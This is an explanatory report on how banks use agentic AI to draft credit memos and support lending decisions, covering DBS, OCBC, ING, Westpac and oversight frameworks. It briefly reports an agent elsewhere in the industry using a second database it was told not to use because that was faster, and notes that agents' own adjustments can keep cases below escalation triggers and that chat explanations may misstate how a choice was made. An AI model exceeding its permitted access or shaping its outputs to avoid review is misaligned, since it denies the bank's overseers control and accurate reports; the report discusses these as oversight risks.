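# Agentic AI in bank lending: how banks use it in credit decisions and what oversight it requires

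## What is agentic AI, and where does it enter a bank's lending process?

Agentic AI is software that uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out using other programs as tools, without needing a new instruction at each step. One such system is called an AI agent. Banks have begun to use agents in the work that precedes a loan, mainly in lending to companies, where staff spend much of their time reading documents and writing about them. Most of that work goes into the credit memo, the document staff use to request approval for a loan. It covers the borrower's finances, the risks and the proposed terms.

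Long before AI agents, consumer lenders were letting statistical models decide many applications with no banker involved, and they have done so for decades. The change agents bring is therefore narrower than the automation of lending decisions, and it is easiest to see by following one loan through a bank.

### A corporate loan from request to monitoring

Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer asks its bank for $20 million to build a second plant. The request goes to the relationship manager, the banker who deals with the client. She collects several years of accounts, the company's forecasts, a list of its existing debts and details of any property it could pledge as security. She or an analyst enters the accounts into the bank's standard template (bankers call this "spreading"), calculates the ratios, compares the company with its competitors and writes the memo.

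The memo then goes to a credit risk manager, who is independent of sales and looks for problems in it. The manager might ask why the forecast assumes a profit margin that the company has never earned, or what happens if the largest customer leaves, and often sends the memo back for more work. Someone with delegated authority, meaning permission to approve credit up to a set limit, can then approve the loan. Larger or riskier loans go higher up, usually to a committee. After the bank pays out the money, staff monitor the loan. They check each new set of accounts against the covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings, and watch for bad news about the borrower.

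An agent could help at almost any of these stages. Observer's *Banking's Next Interface Isn't an App. It's an A.I. Agent* (2026), by an author at the digital-asset bank Sygnum, lists agents that check new customers' identities, screen the press for adverse stories and track portfolios for events that might move markets. Agents also suit gathering material and writing the memo, because these tasks take many steps across many documents. Banks are most cautious about using agents for approval.

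Banks sort the people in this process into three "lines of defence". The relationship manager is in the first line, the business that takes the risk. The credit risk manager is in the second, the risk function, which challenges the business. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs but doesn't redo their work. IBM, which sells AI to banks, argues in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) that all three lines need rethinking once software acts on people's behalf as well as advising them. If the relationship manager uses an agent to write the memo and the credit risk manager uses the same agent to check it, one misreading of the accounts can pass through two lines that are supposed to be independent.

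In consumer lending, by contrast, nobody writes a memo. When someone applies for a credit card, a credit scoring model estimates the chance of default from the application form and the applicant's borrowing history. A set of rules then approves the clearly good applications, refuses the clearly bad ones and sends the rest to a person. This works because consumer loans are small, numerous and alike, so a lender with a million past accounts can measure how well its scores predict default. But the same bank may have only a few hundred loans to mid-sized manufacturers, very few of which have ever defaulted. Banks use scoring models in corporate lending too, but they still want a written argument, and until language models arrived, software could do little to help write one.

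### Four kinds of software read the same accounts

The manufacturer's latest accounts show operating earnings of $8 million (before interest, tax and depreciation), after a $2 million charge for closing a warehouse. With the new loan, its debt would be $30 million, or 3.75 times earnings. If the bank treats the warehouse charge as a one-off and adds it back, earnings rise to $10 million and the multiple falls to 3.0. Suppose the bank's policy caps the multiple at 3.5, and a note near the back of the accounts for each of the two previous years shows a similar "one-off" charge.

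**Rule-based automation** follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, and it follows them the same way every time. It takes earnings from one field and debt from another, divides debt by earnings to get 3.75, and flags a breach of the ceiling. People made all the judgements beforehand, when they chose the ceiling and defined "earnings". The program cannot notice the warehouse, and it may stop if the accounts arrive in an unfamiliar layout.

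A **credit scoring model** takes the multiple and other figures and returns, for instance, a 2% chance of default within a year. Its developers chose the procedure, and data on past borrowers set the weights. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research centre FinRegLab, explains that such models are generally static between updates and give the same output for the same input. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued together in April 2026, notes that developers' judgement still shapes a model's design, inputs and assumptions. The result also depends on the judgement of whoever spread the accounts, because the model can run on earnings of either $8 million or $10 million.

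With a **generative model that answers a prompt**, a person still chooses each step. An analyst uploads the accounts and asks for a summary of the company's debts and main risks. If she asks again, the summary may differ somewhat, because these models produce text by sampling from probabilities. One version might mention the warehouse while another leaves it out. Judgement therefore enters both in what she asks and in how the model selects and words its answer. According to Quick and colleagues, many financial firms first brought in this technology as a "copilot", which drafts and suggests but leaves the final action to an employee.

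An **AI agent** gets a goal, such as "assess whether these accounts support a $20 million loan", and works out the steps itself. Observer describes the mechanism as a loop in which a language model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, until the task is complete. In our example, the agent might open the accounts, send the figures to a calculator and get 3.75. Because that is over the ceiling, it would search the notes for an explanation and find the warehouse charge. It would then retrieve the accounts for the two earlier years to check whether the charge was a one-off. On finding that it wasn't, the agent would leave earnings at $8 million and write a paragraph explaining why.

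The agent did good credit analysis by checking the earlier years without being told to. But on another run it might stop at this year's note, accept the company's description of the charge, add back the $2 million and report a comfortable 3.0. Both reports would probably read well. A chatbot's answer can vary in wording and content, but an agent can also vary in what it investigates, and it makes judgements at every turn of the loop, including when to stop looking. This also makes agents hard to test. Quick and colleagues warn that checking each component on its own may not reveal how the components will behave together.

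Real systems mix these four kinds. An agent can use a calculator, a fixed rule or a scoring model as one of its tools, and most agents inside companies combine fixed rules with some freedom, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). That's probably sensible, since language models can get arithmetic wrong. The consultancy Ankura, which sells advice on these choices, says in an article on Mondaq that organisations often overuse agents because they assume an agent is the natural upgrade to whatever they already have. It recommends rules for repetitive tasks with structured data, predictive models for classification and forecasting, generative AI for summarising documents when no action follows, and agents only for work that involves several decisions, outside tools and changing conditions.

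### No settled meaning of "agentic"

The description of an agent used so far is common but not official. IMDA states that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. Instead, it describes features that agents usually share, namely some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal that a user sets.

Quick and colleagues instead define agentic AI mainly by its self-direction, with potentially little human involvement after someone sets the objective. In its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at the Singapore bank DBS, says in The Business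 Times' *The next phase of innovation in banking* that older automation uses rules to execute known steps, whereas agentic AI can reason, plan, use tools and act across a workflow.

These three definitions are similar. A narrower one comes from Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), developed with banks and technology firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers agents that can act on their own, for example by approving a credit application, but not those that only produce recommendations for a person to review.

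The difference matters for credit memos. Suppose a system plans its own research, pulls documents from six databases, writes a complete memo and then waits for a banker. It is plainly an agent under IMDA's description, which gives creating files as an example of an action. It seems to fall outside SAFR's narrower focus because it only hands a document to a human. Quick and colleagues note that some firms also use "agent" for copilots and advice chatbots that can't take any action. The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'* found that banks are split between calling the systems sophisticated assistants and calling them "digital colleagues". A bank's announcement that it has adopted agentic AI therefore conveys very little on its own. In *An agentic bank?* (2026), the journalists Philip Alexander and Menghan Xiao advise treating such claims with skepticism, partly because the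 term lacks a clear definition.

Two questions from IMDA are more useful than the label "agentic". The first is how wide the system's "action-space" is, meaning what it can access and change. The second is how much autonomy it has in deciding how to reach its goal. The memo-writing system has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space, since it reads widely but changes nothing except a draft. The old automated credit card system has no freedom over its steps but a larger action-space, since it commits the bank's money. Anyone who ranks systems by autonomy alone will put the memo writer first and may overlook the card system's power to make loans.

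### Drafting, recommending and deciding

Corporate lending involves drafting an assessment, recommending and deciding. People confuse these acts because a credit memo normally contains both the assessment and the recommendation, and is written to obtain the decision. Drafting an assessment means describing what the borrower earns and owes, and what could go wrong. Recommending means proposing what the bank should do, such as lend $20 million over five years with the new plant as security. Deciding means using delegated authority to commit the bank.

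A draft written by AI contains many judgements even before the recommendation, so the AI can shape a lending decision that a person formally makes. Banks often reassure people that the AI only drafts and people decide. That can accurately describe who has formal authority, but it is less reassuring about who exercised judgement.

Some of these choices concern what to include. The manufacturer's accounts, forecasts and press coverage might run to a thousand pages and the memo to twenty, so the person or software writing it has to leave out nearly all of the material. A credit risk manager can challenge a weak argument in the memo much more easily than the omission of a lawsuit she has never heard of. Other choices affect the figures. "Debt is 3.0 times earnings" depends on a decision about the warehouse, though it looks like a fact copied from the accounts, and in this case that decision determines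 whether the loan falls within the policy ceiling. Wording matters as well. "The company has some customer concentration" and "two customers provide 60% of sales" can both be true of the same business, but a credit committee will react to them differently.

A junior analyst makes all these choices too, and nobody says she has approved the loan. The difference is that her manager can ask why she added back the charge, and learns over the years where her work tends to be weak.

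A tool that extracts a company's earnings from documents has to judge what counts as earnings. This complicates a distinction that Chris Robinson, chief technology officer of the financial services firm IQ-EQ, drew in The Business Times. He said that a tool that extracts information from documents carries very different risks from an agent that provides recommendations. The distinction does hold for details such as a company's registered address.

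A better test is what happens if the output is wrong. MAS takes roughly this approach in the AI guidelines it published in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as in proofreading e-mails or summarising internal meetings, while AI for credit decisions needs stringent scrutiny. On the logic of the guidelines, AI that drafts a credit memo should be treated much more like AI for credit decisions than AI that proofreads e-mails, because a wrong figure in the memo can lead a bank to lend $20 million to the wrong borrower.

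### When a person has to look

The bank must decide when a person reviews what the agent produces. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant points, such as before it writes to a database, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. In the fourth, nobody approves anything while the agent works, though someone may audit its actions later.

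Banks mostly use two terms to describe human oversight. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. "Review by exception" means that a person sees only the cases that a rule or the system itself escalates. Automated card decisions have always used review by exception, since people see only the applications that are neither clearly approved nor clearly declined. For an agent, "human in the loop" is vague unless it specifies what the person approves. A banker who signs off a finished memo has approved that output, but not the searches, adjustments and omissions that produced it, which she may not know about.

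Review by exception appeals to banks because it resembles an existing practice. Observer compares an agent's limits to delegated authority, under which an employee acts within defined limits and escalates anything larger. The comparison works for transaction size, which software can check exactly, but less well for unusual loans. An experienced banker with authority up to $5 million will still refer a $2 million loan to a superior if something about it bothers her, even though no written limit requires it. The FSB seems to have grown warier of such analogies. In its final guidance of October 2026, it dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports, and cautioned that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also asked firms to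 set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

Escalation triggers are hard to write well because the agent's own adjustments can determine whether a case is escalated. Suppose the bank instructs its agent to escalate any borrower whose debt exceeds 3.5 times earnings. The manufacturer's ratio is 3.75 if the agent leaves the warehouse charge in place, so a person reviews the case. If the agent adds the charge back to earnings, the ratio falls to 3.0 and nobody reviews the adjustment.

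## How does an agentic system write a credit memo?

In August 2026 DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced that it was giving about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers a system that writes the first draft of a credit memo. According to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, this is the bank's most advanced use of agents.

### The DBS rollout

DBS first tried the system with 150 employees. WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026) reports that the wider rollout covers memos for large and mid-sized corporate clients. According to the bank's statement of 19 August, summarised in finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, specialised agents perform more than 70 tasks. They combine annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records into a draft for review. Bankers then ask the agents for more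 research and add what they know about the client.

DBS has used the number 70 for both agents and tasks. In May the chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told The Business Times that the work used "as many as 70 agents", and Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's data chief, described a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents to Computer Weekly. The August statement refers to tasks. One agent can perform several tasks, and an "agent" in such a chain might be little more than a language model with one narrow instruction. The number is therefore evidence that DBS divided the work finely, but not of how much freedom any part of the system has.

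DBS says that memos and related credit work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it wants to cut that time by at least 30%. For a manager at the 40% maximum, a 30% cut would free 12% of the week, or about five hours out of 40. A manager who spends 20% of the week on this work would get back only 6%. DBS may beat its target, but press reports of the announcement give no measured saving from the pilot. Any saving it reports will also depend on whether it counts the time staff spend checking AI drafts, which is work they didn't have before.

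Abhilash Sridharan expects a much larger change than DBS is targeting. In McKinsey's *The paradigm shift*, Sridharan expects bank employees to go from spending 80% of their time on coordination and rule-based work, including writing credit memos, to spending 80% on customers, decisions and innovation.

Tan said that the credit manager still makes the final decision. The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit* also notes that DBS does not describe the agents as making the credit decision. Public accounts of the system describe its inputs and outputs but give little detail about how it turns one into the other. Other builders have published more about how their systems work.

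### Dividing the work

In this invented example, a haulage company asks for a loan to build a depot. It earned $12 million last year before interest, tax and depreciation. With the new loan, it would owe $8 million a year in interest and repayments, which bankers call debt service. The bank's policy requires earnings of at least 1.25 times debt service. According to a note in the accounts, $2.5 million of the earnings came from selling trucks for more than their recorded value.

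The first design choice is how to divide the job. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists the main tasks in commercial lending: entering the accounts into the bank's template, extracting covenants, researching the industry and drafting the memo. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes a three-layer system. Agents in the first layer read annual reports and other data, calculate key measures and draft passages. The second layer checks each step for missing data, faulty logic and breaches of policy, and the third combines the findings into one document.

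In this kind of system, developers fix the layers in advance and the models make choices within them. A bank could instead let one agent plan the whole investigation, which would suit an unusual borrower better but be harder to test. DBS leans towards fixed layers. Panchmatia told Computer Weekly that banks should be "more deterministic" in how they build agents until they understand what the agents are doing. DBS limits the number of steps in each chain and runs checks between stages, partly because a failure in a long chain is hard to trace.

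Narrow agents are easier to instruct and test, but each works with less information. For the haulage company, an agent reading the fleet plan might find that the company sells some trucks every year, while the agent calculating coverage has only the earnings figure. Unless the system passes along the information about these sales, neither agent will identify them as relevant to the loan.

### Finding the right pages

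In Panchmatia's example of the old way of working, a banker worked from a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of about the same length, the client's financials and industry analysis. An agent needs a way to find the few relevant passages. The system usually searches the documents first and gives the language model only the passages it finds.

OCBC, another Singapore bank, has published its approach in some detail. Simple search tools look for passages that resemble the question, but *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Ng, Tee and colleagues, 2026) points out that such passages can be useless. A search for a company's earnings, for example, may return two pages of accounting policy that use the word "earnings" repeatedly but contain no information about that company's earnings.

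OCBC's system retrieves passages in two phases. First, it runs a keyword search alongside a search by meaning and keeps the top 50 results. Then a small language model checks whether each passage is relevant and contains supporting evidence, and a larger one scores how useful the passage would be to a credit analyst. The system discards anything below a set score.

People choose the indexes, the number 50 and the cut-off as fixed settings, while the models assess relevance and usefulness. Together, the settings and assessments determine which passages reach the analyst. A high cut-off keeps the set short and focused but raises the chance of losing something important. If the note about truck sales scores just below the cut-off, every later step will treat the full $12 million as ordinary earnings, and nothing in the finished memo will look wrong.

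More than 800 OCBC analysts use the system. Ng and colleagues, who work at the bank, report that it cut document review from several hours to about three minutes. They also report that it retrieves information better than simpler systems, but they give no accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how often the system misses a note like the one about the trucks.

### Extracting the figures

Once the system has found the right page, copying a number from it is often easy, but accounts contain many numbers that could reasonably be called earnings. These may be for the parent company or the whole group, for this year or for last year as later restated, and before or after exceptional items. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examines company filings in which every figure has a machine-readable tag. Even there, the hard part of extraction is choosing among figures that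 the filing's structure makes equally valid.

To limit this problem, OCBC's software reads only simple tables automatically. It leaves complicated ones, such as those with merged cells or several levels of headings, whole and attaches the document name and page number so that an analyst can check them by hand. Checking takes some time, but it seems wise because a program that misreads a column heading can report last year's debt as this year's.

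*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes a system for the presentations that banks use in credit reviews and financing pitches. The system stores each figure in a registry with its unit, period, provenance label, source and any formula. When the bank holds information that the system can't get, it records a named gap in the registry. Recording the gap matters because language models are good at producing plausible text, and a plausible number in place of a missing one is a serious error in a credit memo.

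### Calculating the ratio

Calculation is the step that fixed software can take over almost completely. In *CIFQA* (2026), a design for answering financial questions, the language model interprets the question and plans the work, while ordinary Python code does all the arithmetic. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) proposes a similar division as a general rule, in which the model handles language, code handles anything with a single correct answer, and a human makes the final decision.

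For the haulage company, the code divides $12 million by $8 million and returns 1.5, which is above 1.25, so the loan passes. But if the truck sales were a one-off, the bank can count on only $9.5 million in earnings. The code then returns 1.19 and the loan fails.

Both calculations are correct. They differ only in whether they assume the $2.5 million gain will recur, which is a credit judgement. The bank can also expect just part of it to recur. The company needs $10 million of earnings to reach 1.25, so the loan passes if the bank expects as little as $500,000 of the gain each year. Suppose truck sales brought in between $300,000 and $700,000 in each of the previous five years. An agent can collect those figures in seconds, but they don't establish how much will recur. Someone has to form a view on used-truck prices, how many old trucks the company has left, and whether it sold so many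 last year because it was short of cash.

Having code do the arithmetic and people make the decisions is a good rule, but it doesn't cover the choice of what goes into the formula. A language model will normally make that choice before a banker sees the ratio, as with the manufacturer's warehouse charge.

### Comparing the borrower with policy and with its peers

Code can also compare 1.19 with 1.25, but much of a bank's lending policy is prose, and some of it requires interpretation. While a search tool can find the rule "exclude income that is not expected to continue", a model or a person must decide whether it covers income from truck sales.

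The agent has more freedom when it compares the haulage company with its peers. Whether the company looks strong depends on which peers the agent chooses, and both a national parcel carrier and a regional fleet of refrigerated trucks could qualify. Some of the most useful findings may come from this freedom. Panchmatia said DBS's agents had raised points a banker might not have thought of straight away, such as what a client's competitors were doing in other markets, and that some clients welcomed the ideas. These are anecdotes from the bank that built the system, but they suggest that the agents can do more than save time.

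### Writing the draft

The system now has to turn its figures, passages and comparisons into an argument. The simplest method is to give everything to a language model and ask for a memo. Gibert and colleagues restrict the model much more. Fixed "playbooks" set out the pages. A model states the recommendation, and the surrounding text combines ready-made templates and clauses with passages that a model selects, orders or writes. The text has a slot for each figure, and software fills it from the registry.

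A checking program then rejects any number that did not come through a slot. In the paper's illustration, the registry holds a debt multiple of 2.99, and the program rejects a sentence that rounds it to "about 3.0". Another check rejects a title that describes the multiple as falling when the registry shows it rose. The checking is pedantic, but it lets a reader trace any figure back to a source or a formula.

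The approach seems to help, at least by Gibert and colleagues' measure. They compared the full system with the same fairly small language model writing from a short prompt. Five AI judges, reading text only, scored the full system 20 to 34 points higher out of 95. That put it roughly level with drafts written directly by Claude Opus, a stronger model. But no bankers scored the drafts, and the developers had improved the system over several rounds on the same 17 documents.

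Slots guarantee that the memo matches the registry, but they don't correct a registry entry that rests on poor judgement. If the system misjudges the haulage company's recurring earnings and enters them as $12 million, the draft will show coverage of 1.5 throughout.

*Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (2025) examines another design, in which a group of agents debates the favourable and adverse signs about a corporate borrower under set rules. It compares this group with a single agent that lists the signs. In the haulage case, one agent might argue that fleet renewal produces gains every year, and another that last year's gains came from a fire sale. A banker would learn more from that exchange than from a paragraph that confidently argued one side.

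### Checking the draft against its sources

A checking agent compares each claim in the draft with its source and flags any conflict. Rule-based software can confirm that a quoted figure appears on the cited page, but deciding whether a passage supports a sentence requires a model. The error rate per claim must be very low because a memo contains so many claims. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that official filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims in AI-written investment memos, yet about four in ten memos contained at least one such claim.

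The checking can also be divided among several agents. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) tested this on 300 artificial credit memos of about 1,100 words each. One agent checked a memo against six written requirements, then a team of three agents, all running on the same model, checked the same memo against two requirements each. On the three models that had missed some of the errors that came with an explanation, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of them, although the gain on one of the three could have been chance.

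The team also raised more false alarms with all four models tested, and it processed more than twice as much text. With the strongest model, a single agent already caught nearly every error, so the team added little except false alarms. Most of those came from the agent responsible for the borrower's stated income. It flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance, because only another agent had been given the requirement that covered that sentence. With every model, running the single agent three times and flagging whatever any run flagged caught more errors than the team did. A bank that wants a more thorough check should probably try running a single agent several times before it builds a team.

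One of Liu's planted errors is especially relevant to the haulage company. The memo gives the borrower's monthly income as 37,000 Taiwan dollars but calculates affordability on 31,700, with a note that non-recurring overtime is excluded. The test counts this as an error because the written requirement allows only the stated income, though a careful banker would often leave out income that won't recur. The checking agent can detect that the two figures differ, but whether the adjustment is a mistake depends on what the bank wants its memos to do.

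Checking against sources has the same limit. If the draft includes the $2.5 million and explains that the company renews its fleet regularly, both the figure and the explanation may match the accounts. But no document contains next year's truck sales, so the checker can't verify them.

### Revising it with the banker

At DBS, the system produces a draft in a standard format, which Panchmatia says isn't ready for approval. The relationship manager uses a chat window to ask the system to justify its conclusions and provide evidence. In the haulage case, she might ask what the coverage ratio would be without the truck sales. She may also know something that isn't in any document, such as the owner telling her over lunch that he was selling trucks to pay a tax bill.

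A good system would let the banker change that one judgement and then recalculate everything that depends on it. The registry in Gibert and colleagues' design suits this because changing one entry can update every slot that uses it. A model or a person still has to rewrite the sentences around the slots, because "comfortable coverage" is no longer true at 1.19. If the banker wants to know why the draft included the gain, she is better off asking for the source page than for an explanation in the chat, where the model writes a new answer that may defend the choice well without accurately describing how the system made it.

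The bank can also learn from its staff's revisions. Han Kwee Juan, who runs institutional banking at DBS, says the system captures the knowledge of experienced relationship and credit risk managers and makes it available across the bank, as Rojan (2026) reports in *DBS rolls out agentic AI for corporate credit assessments*. That could help bankers, particularly junior ones, but it could also spread bad habits. If the experienced bankers usually counted truck sales as ordinary earnings, 1,500 people may start receiving drafts that do the same.

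### What the agents may not do

McKinsey's main case is an unnamed financial institution that uses agents to draft financial-risk analyses of corporate clients. The agents analyze profit, cash flow and the balance sheet, compare the client with its peers, and flag missing information and departures from policy. McKinsey reports that this halved the time such analyses take. Unlike DBS's 30%, that is a reported result, but it covers only one part of the credit review, and McKinsey advises banks on these projects.

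The main restriction in McKinsey's case is that a credit officer must review the draft, and edit it where necessary, before anyone can approve it as final. McKinsey also recommends a "critic" agent that comments on data and outputs, and a control agent that compares the system's activity with bank policy. It would not apply the same restriction to simpler, lower-risk loans, for which it envisages agentic systems that allow instant credit decisions.

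DBS also keeps approval with people, and it restricts how the agents work. Panchmatia gave the example of an agent that is told to use only one of the two databases it can access, but finds that using both is faster. He said this had happened elsewhere in the industry but not at DBS. He thinks the system should flag any such deviation and stop for review. This matters for a credit memo because the second database might hold another client's confidential information.

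The most explicit restrictions are in *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a research prototype for consumer loans. It gives a human reviewer evidence similar to that in a corporate credit memo, but doesn't write a memo. A credit scoring model estimates the risk of default from 18 facts, such as income and loan size. A router sends each of the reviewer's questions to a specialised component: policy questions go to a search of the lending policy, numerical questions about the loan portfolio go to a database tool, and "why" questions go to the components that explain the risk estimate.

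CredWise's database tool can read only approved tables. It blocks commands that would delete data and requests that combine several commands. The policy search can't alter the estimate of default risk, and the final package keeps that estimate, the policy extracts and the database results separate so that a reviewer won't mistake the model's explanation for the bank's policy. The system doesn't make the final lending decision. The design is interesting, but the evidence for it is limited because Tiwari tested the complete package on only one applicant.

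An agent with read-only access cannot change the database, however badly it reasons. But a rule that an officer must review the draft works only if the officer actually reviews it, which is less likely at the end of a long day, when the draft is well written and the last 30 were fine.

CredWise can also keep its language model from influencing its central number, which is harder for a corporate memo system to do. The number's 18 inputs are standard fields in a loan record, and the model doesn't determine any of them. The haulage company's coverage ratio has only two inputs, but one of them, earnings, depends on how the agent interpreted a note about trucks. The agent still makes that judgment even if the bank forbids it to approve the loan. A bank that wants a person to decide must also require a banker to review each unusual item and agree on its treatment before an agent adjusts earnings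 or leaves them unchanged.

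## How far have banks handed lending decisions to AI agents?

Banks have given agents much of the preparatory work for loans. At least one bank also lets an agent suggest what to do with difficult applications. None of the lenders described below says that an agent approves loans on its own. However, most of them are large banks describing their own projects, and a smaller lender may have gone further without announcing it.

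The simplest way to compare lenders is to ask whether their software drafts documents, recommends decisions or approves loans on its own. A bank can report many automated decisions without using any AI agents, because consumer lenders already automate many approvals with credit scoring models.

### Automated decisions that don't involve agents

OCBC reports that it uses 400 AI models to make six million decisions a day, including in credit scoring. These scoring models aren't agentic AI, since they don't choose their own steps. Many of the six million decisions are probably very small, such as whether a card payment looks suspicious.

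The best-known British figures on autonomy come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figure still circulates, for example in Newsbeast's *Τράπεζες και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, but it dates from November 2024 and mostly describes older technology. Gradient boosting, a statistical method common in credit scoring, accounted for 32% of the uses, while foundation models, which include the language models inside agents, accounted for 17%.

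The 2% is also a share of uses, which can differ greatly from the share of decisions. A bank with 50 uses of AI, one of which approves credit cards automatically, would report that 2% of its uses are fully autonomous, even if that one system decided a million applications a year and the other 49 summarised meetings.

### Gathering, checking and drafting

Most AI agents that banks have announced prepare files for bankers. At TD, a Canadian bank that also lends in the United States, the first agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Crosman (2026) reports that it cuts 15 hours from the time needed for a mortgage decision, though it doesn't make the decision itself.

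Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, uses AI agents for mortgages and credit cards, according to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*. For mortgages, one agent sorts the transactions on an applicant's bank statements, a second extracts the figures from payslips, and a third checks those figures against the bank's policy. The two payslip agents also work on credit card applications. A banker then reviews the output and continues with the application.

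Andrew McMullan, Westpac's chief data, digital and AI officer, said verifying a payslip is "full of policy judgements". For instance, the bank has to decide whether regular overtime counts as income, which can determine how much the applicant may borrow.

McMullan said the agents had saved more than 150,000 hours over an unspecified period. He was speaking at an event run by Amazon's cloud business, which supplied the software. Westpac handles about 32,000 payslips a week, so if the agents saved all those hours on payslips in a single year, they saved a little over five minutes on each, which is believable. McMullan stressed that the agents are running in the bank's live systems.

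In corporate lending, the DBS memo writer belongs in this group. So does a system at First Bank in Taiwan, which began using generative AI in 2025 to write credit review reports for consumer and corporate lending. The reports combine the customer's finances, credit history and risk assessment, according to 聯合新聞網's *公股銀拚 AI 運用多頭並進 今年聚焦兩大應用發展*. First Bank calls the system generative AI and does not claim it is agentic. A bank can automate much of the drafting without software that plans its own work.

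Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest state-owned commercial lender, has built an "intelligent credit assistant" to support staff throughout the lending process, according to ECNS's *Financial majors step up AI-driven strategic overhaul* (2026). That could mean anything from looking up a rule to proposing a credit limit, though "support" implies that staff still make the decisions.

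The US regional bank b1BANK has announced agents that will produce referenced assessments against its policies for its operations and risk teams to review. The Paypers' *b1BANK and Covecta deploy agentic AI across banking workflows* reports that the work will begin with "post-close review", or checking loans after the bank has made them, so at first the agents won't affect whether anyone gets a loan. The article's figure of a 50% rise in productivity is the vendor Covecta's own, for its British clients.

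### Recommending what to do

ING's mortgage agent in the Netherlands goes further by suggesting, within a minute, how customers whose applications don't fit the bank's standard policy could still get a suitable offer. About 80% of applications don't fit that policy, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *ING zet AI in bij beoordeling hypotheekaanvragen* (2026). Common reasons include loans from family, existing debts and approaching retirement.

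ING's approach reverses the usual plan for automation. McKinsey recommends leaving simple, low-risk cases to agents, having officers step in selectively on moderately complicated ones, and keeping the most complex ones mostly manual. ING is using its agent for cases that the standard rules don't settle and that require judgement. Assessors probably need the most help with these cases, but a plausible suggestion could also influence them the most here.

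ING says an employee remains responsible for the assessment and makes the final decision on every application. Jacques Schram, a senior manager in its mortgage business, adds that employees must always be able to explain their decisions. He says errors are "sporadic" because the agent receives only the bank's policy and the customer's data. Limiting the inputs gives some protection against invented facts, but an agent can still misapply the policy.

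Use of the agent was also modest. In June 2026, 50 of ING's 300 Dutch mortgage assessors were using it, and it helped them with 40% of their applications. If all assessors handle similar numbers of applications, the agent helped with roughly 7% of the total.

In 2025, ING's chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, said that mortgage customers would deal with a digital agent instead of a person, and that the agent would collect their data and do the credit checks. Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* reports both that plan and the bank's extension of its present, less ambitious system, in which the agent assists and an employee decides.

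### Decisions in minutes

ING's German business has automated more of the process for some mortgages. ING Deutschland (2026) announced that it had launched a service that checks an application in at most 30 minutes, down from about six days. According to Mitteldeutsche Zeitung's *ING will Baukredite mit KI in 30 Minuten prüfen*, AI collects details such as floor area and plot size from public and official sources. With the customer's consent, software then examines the customer's bank account to assess creditworthiness.

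The bank didn't describe the software as an agent. It planned to handle 15 to 20% of the mortgages from its broker Interhyp this way and said a person would still decide on each loan, but that person's role is unclear. If the automated checks all find no problems, the person may have little to do except confirm the result.

Reports differ on whether AI is already speeding up Deutsche Bank's corporate lending decisions. The bank's technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, told Reuters in October 2026 that decisions for smaller companies could go from weeks to minutes, and those for multinationals from months to weeks. According to the English version of the story, CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, AI is already helping to make some decisions this fast, and the project went live in the summer. In German, Sims and Ersen (2026), in *Deutsche Bank macht sich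 fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"*, present the faster decisions as a goal and report that the project has started.

It is not publicly known whether a person still approves each of these loans. Marcus Chromik, the bank's chief risk officer, told McKinsey that agents help draft analyses so that credit officers can spend their time where their judgement matters most. He also recommended keeping humans in the loop. This suggests that a banker still signs off, at least on larger loans. But if the whole decision takes minutes, the banker would have time to read a one-page summary but hardly three years of accounts.

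An agent can also sell a loan without human contact while people or older models control the credit decision. Ukrainian bankers told a round table in 2026 that agents were already selling loans and had closed the first deals without a person, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-агенти*. The bankers thought it was too early to hand over decisions completely, because AI still makes errors and invents facts.

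### What the surveys count

The most useful survey of how common AI agents are is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It covered 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions, which responded between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these 352 firms, 52% reported that they were at least piloting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% having moved on to wider use.

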